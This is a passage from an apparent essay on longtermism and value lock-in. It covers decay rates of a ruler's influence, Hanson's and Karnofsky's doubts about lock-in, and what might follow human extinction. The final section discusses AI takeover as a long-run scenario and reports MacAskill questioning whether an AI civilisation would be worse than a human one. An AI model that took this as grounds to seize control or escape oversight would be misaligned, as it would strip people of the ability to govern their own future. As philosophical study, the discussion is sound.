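For example, suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a rebellion, succession or change of mind ends a ruler's influence, and a 1 in a billion chance that an encounter with aliens does. The influence would last about 1,000 years on average. If the ruler eliminated the internal causes, it would last about a billion years on average. If the remaining risk also kept falling fast enough, as in lock-in escape velocity, the influence might never end.

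We don't know whether such control is possible, but uncertainty about r makes very long-lasting effects more likely than they would be at the average rate. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million a year. At the average rate, about 1 in 2,000, an effect would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 10,000 years. The actual chance is about 49.5%, because the effect almost certainly survives if the lower rate is correct.

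This reasoning becomes less convincing as the low rate becomes less likely. Tarsney shows that if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity settles space and, given that, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is at most 1 in a million, the extinction grant is still worth at least 47 times as much as the public health grant. He worries about relying on such tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Someone who thinks permanent control is fairly likely doesn't have to rely on them as much.

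We also can't tell from a low r which ruler to prefer. We might be confident that the first ruler's choices would last for a billion years and still have no idea whose choices would be better.

### Hanson's and Karnofsky's doubts about lock-in

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a critical review of *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson argues that immortality isn't enough to keep an agent's values stable or to let it take over the world. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change. Software doesn't age either, yet it changes and gradually stops working well. Many immortal agents could also go on competing with one another.

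Hanson thinks that only a very fast AI takeoff could plausibly give one power the kind of control MacAskill describes, and he doubts that such a takeoff will happen. He adds that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its control wouldn't last forever.

He is right that immortality alone isn't enough. But an institution run by AGI might be able to restore its founders from a backup and ask them to check its current officials, which no city has ever been able to do. A commenter on the review argues that firms do age, because founders leave and their successors become complacent. If so, an institution that could prevent these changes might last much longer than a firm.

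MacAskill's later work depends less on a sudden takeoff. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he expects even a small national lead to become decisive during an intelligence explosion, and he describes treaties and space settlement as ways for early arrangements to last without a single ruler. Hanson's point about aliens implies that a ruler could not go unchallenged forever, but a billion years would be long enough for the ruler's identity to matter enormously.

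Hanson's stronger objection is that the guardians of a long reflection could themselves freeze the world's values. He expects this to happen much faster than competition would produce a single set of values. MacAskill's book recognises a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to make some institutions permanent to prevent a more complete lock-in. But recognising the paradox doesn't explain how to stop those institutions from taking more power than they need.

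Karnofsky accepts that lock-in is a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. In his Cold Takes post, he calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident about it. He thinks most of his argument holds without lock-in, because this century could still be humanity's last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different.

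He describes three kinds of long-run future. In one, governments lock in whatever features of society they choose. In another, military competition fills the galaxy with hard-working, aggressive beings who do little except gather resources. In the third, society stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because someone deliberately kept it that way.

A ruler's particular values would settle what happened only in the first of these futures. But if the first decisive entity chose which of the three came about, that choice might be the most important event in history. A ruler who created a lasting open society and then retired would leave almost everything to other people, but under a different ruler those people might have had no say.

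### What might follow extinction or an AI takeover

People who accept the wash-out objection often make an exception for human extinction, because it seems certain to last. MacAskill argues that the case for this exception is weaker than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a better than 50% chance that another species would build a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually take our place.

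If each of these has exactly a 50% chance and they are independent, there is a 75% chance that some civilisation would replace ours. Preventing human extinction would then raise the chance of a civilisation existing here by only 25 percentage points. If the replacement would be as good as ours on average, preventing extinction would be worth 75% less than it first appears, the figure MacAskill gives as an example. Extinction would be a greater loss if the replacement took hundreds of millions of years to arrive, since many galaxies would have moved out of reach by then.

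Tarsney's model allows for this by counting a new civilisation as a nullifying event. He assumes that replacements would appear at most about once every million years. At that rate, the chance that nobody had replaced humanity after three million years would be only 5%. The true rate could be far lower. He cites research in which plausible estimates of how often civilisations arise in the universe differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude.

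An AI takeover would be even less likely to leave the universe empty, because the AI would probably build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run therefore has to believe that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one. Many people do believe this, but MacAskill sees no strong reason to accept that judgement while refusing to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

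One possible reason is that human societies may be much more like one another than like an AI civilisation. MacAskill grants that this may be true, but he still thinks human-directed futures could vary dramatically in value. We might reasonably be more confident in comparing humans with a particular misaligned AI than in comparing two countries, but that wouldn't show that the choice between the countries had no lasting effect.

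A permanent ruler could have a more lasting effect than human extinction. After extinction, nobody would be left on Earth to stop another species from building a civilisation or aliens from settling the planet. A permanent ruler could stop the other species and might be able to stop the aliens.
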